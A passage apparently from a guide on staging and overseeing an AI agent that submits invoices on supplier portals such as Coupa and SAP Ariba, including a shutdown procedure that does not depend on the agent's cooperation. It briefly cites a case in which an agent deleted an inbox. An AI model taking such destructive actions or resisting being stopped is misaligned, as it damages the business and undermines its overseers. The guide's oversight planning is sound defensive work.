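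**Limited writing.** Next, the agent proposes invoices and confirmations, and the clerk submits them. If the proposals are right, the separate program takes over submitting them, up to a limit of, say, ten a day, which the distributor gradually raises.

Each portal needs its own trial, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the other 11. After a redesign or a change of model, the agent should go back to the read-only run on the affected portal for a few days.

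### Stopping the agent

The distributor needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, as the case of the deleted inbox shows. An employee should be able to do the following without help from the agent's vendor:

1. Stop the scheduler, the agent and the program that submits its proposals.
2. Deactivate the agent's user in the portal from an administrator's account.
3. End the user's open sessions, since deactivation may not do this on every portal, and replace its passwords and API keys.
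4. Compare everything the accounts changed since the last good run with the program's log.

On Coupa, only an administrator can reactivate a deactivated user, and the administrator must then reassign that user's customers. If all of a company's administrators have been inactive for 90 days, another user can ask for administrator rights but has to give the administrators two weeks to respond. At least two employees should therefore have those rights and use them regularly. SAP Ariba allows only one administrator per supplier account, so several people need to know how to reach that person.

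The distributor should rehearse the shutdown during the trial and time it. If the program submits 200 invoices an hour, a 15-minute delay means 50 more invoices to check or cancel. A clerk then has to do the portal work by hand, so at least one employee should keep doing it often enough to remember how.
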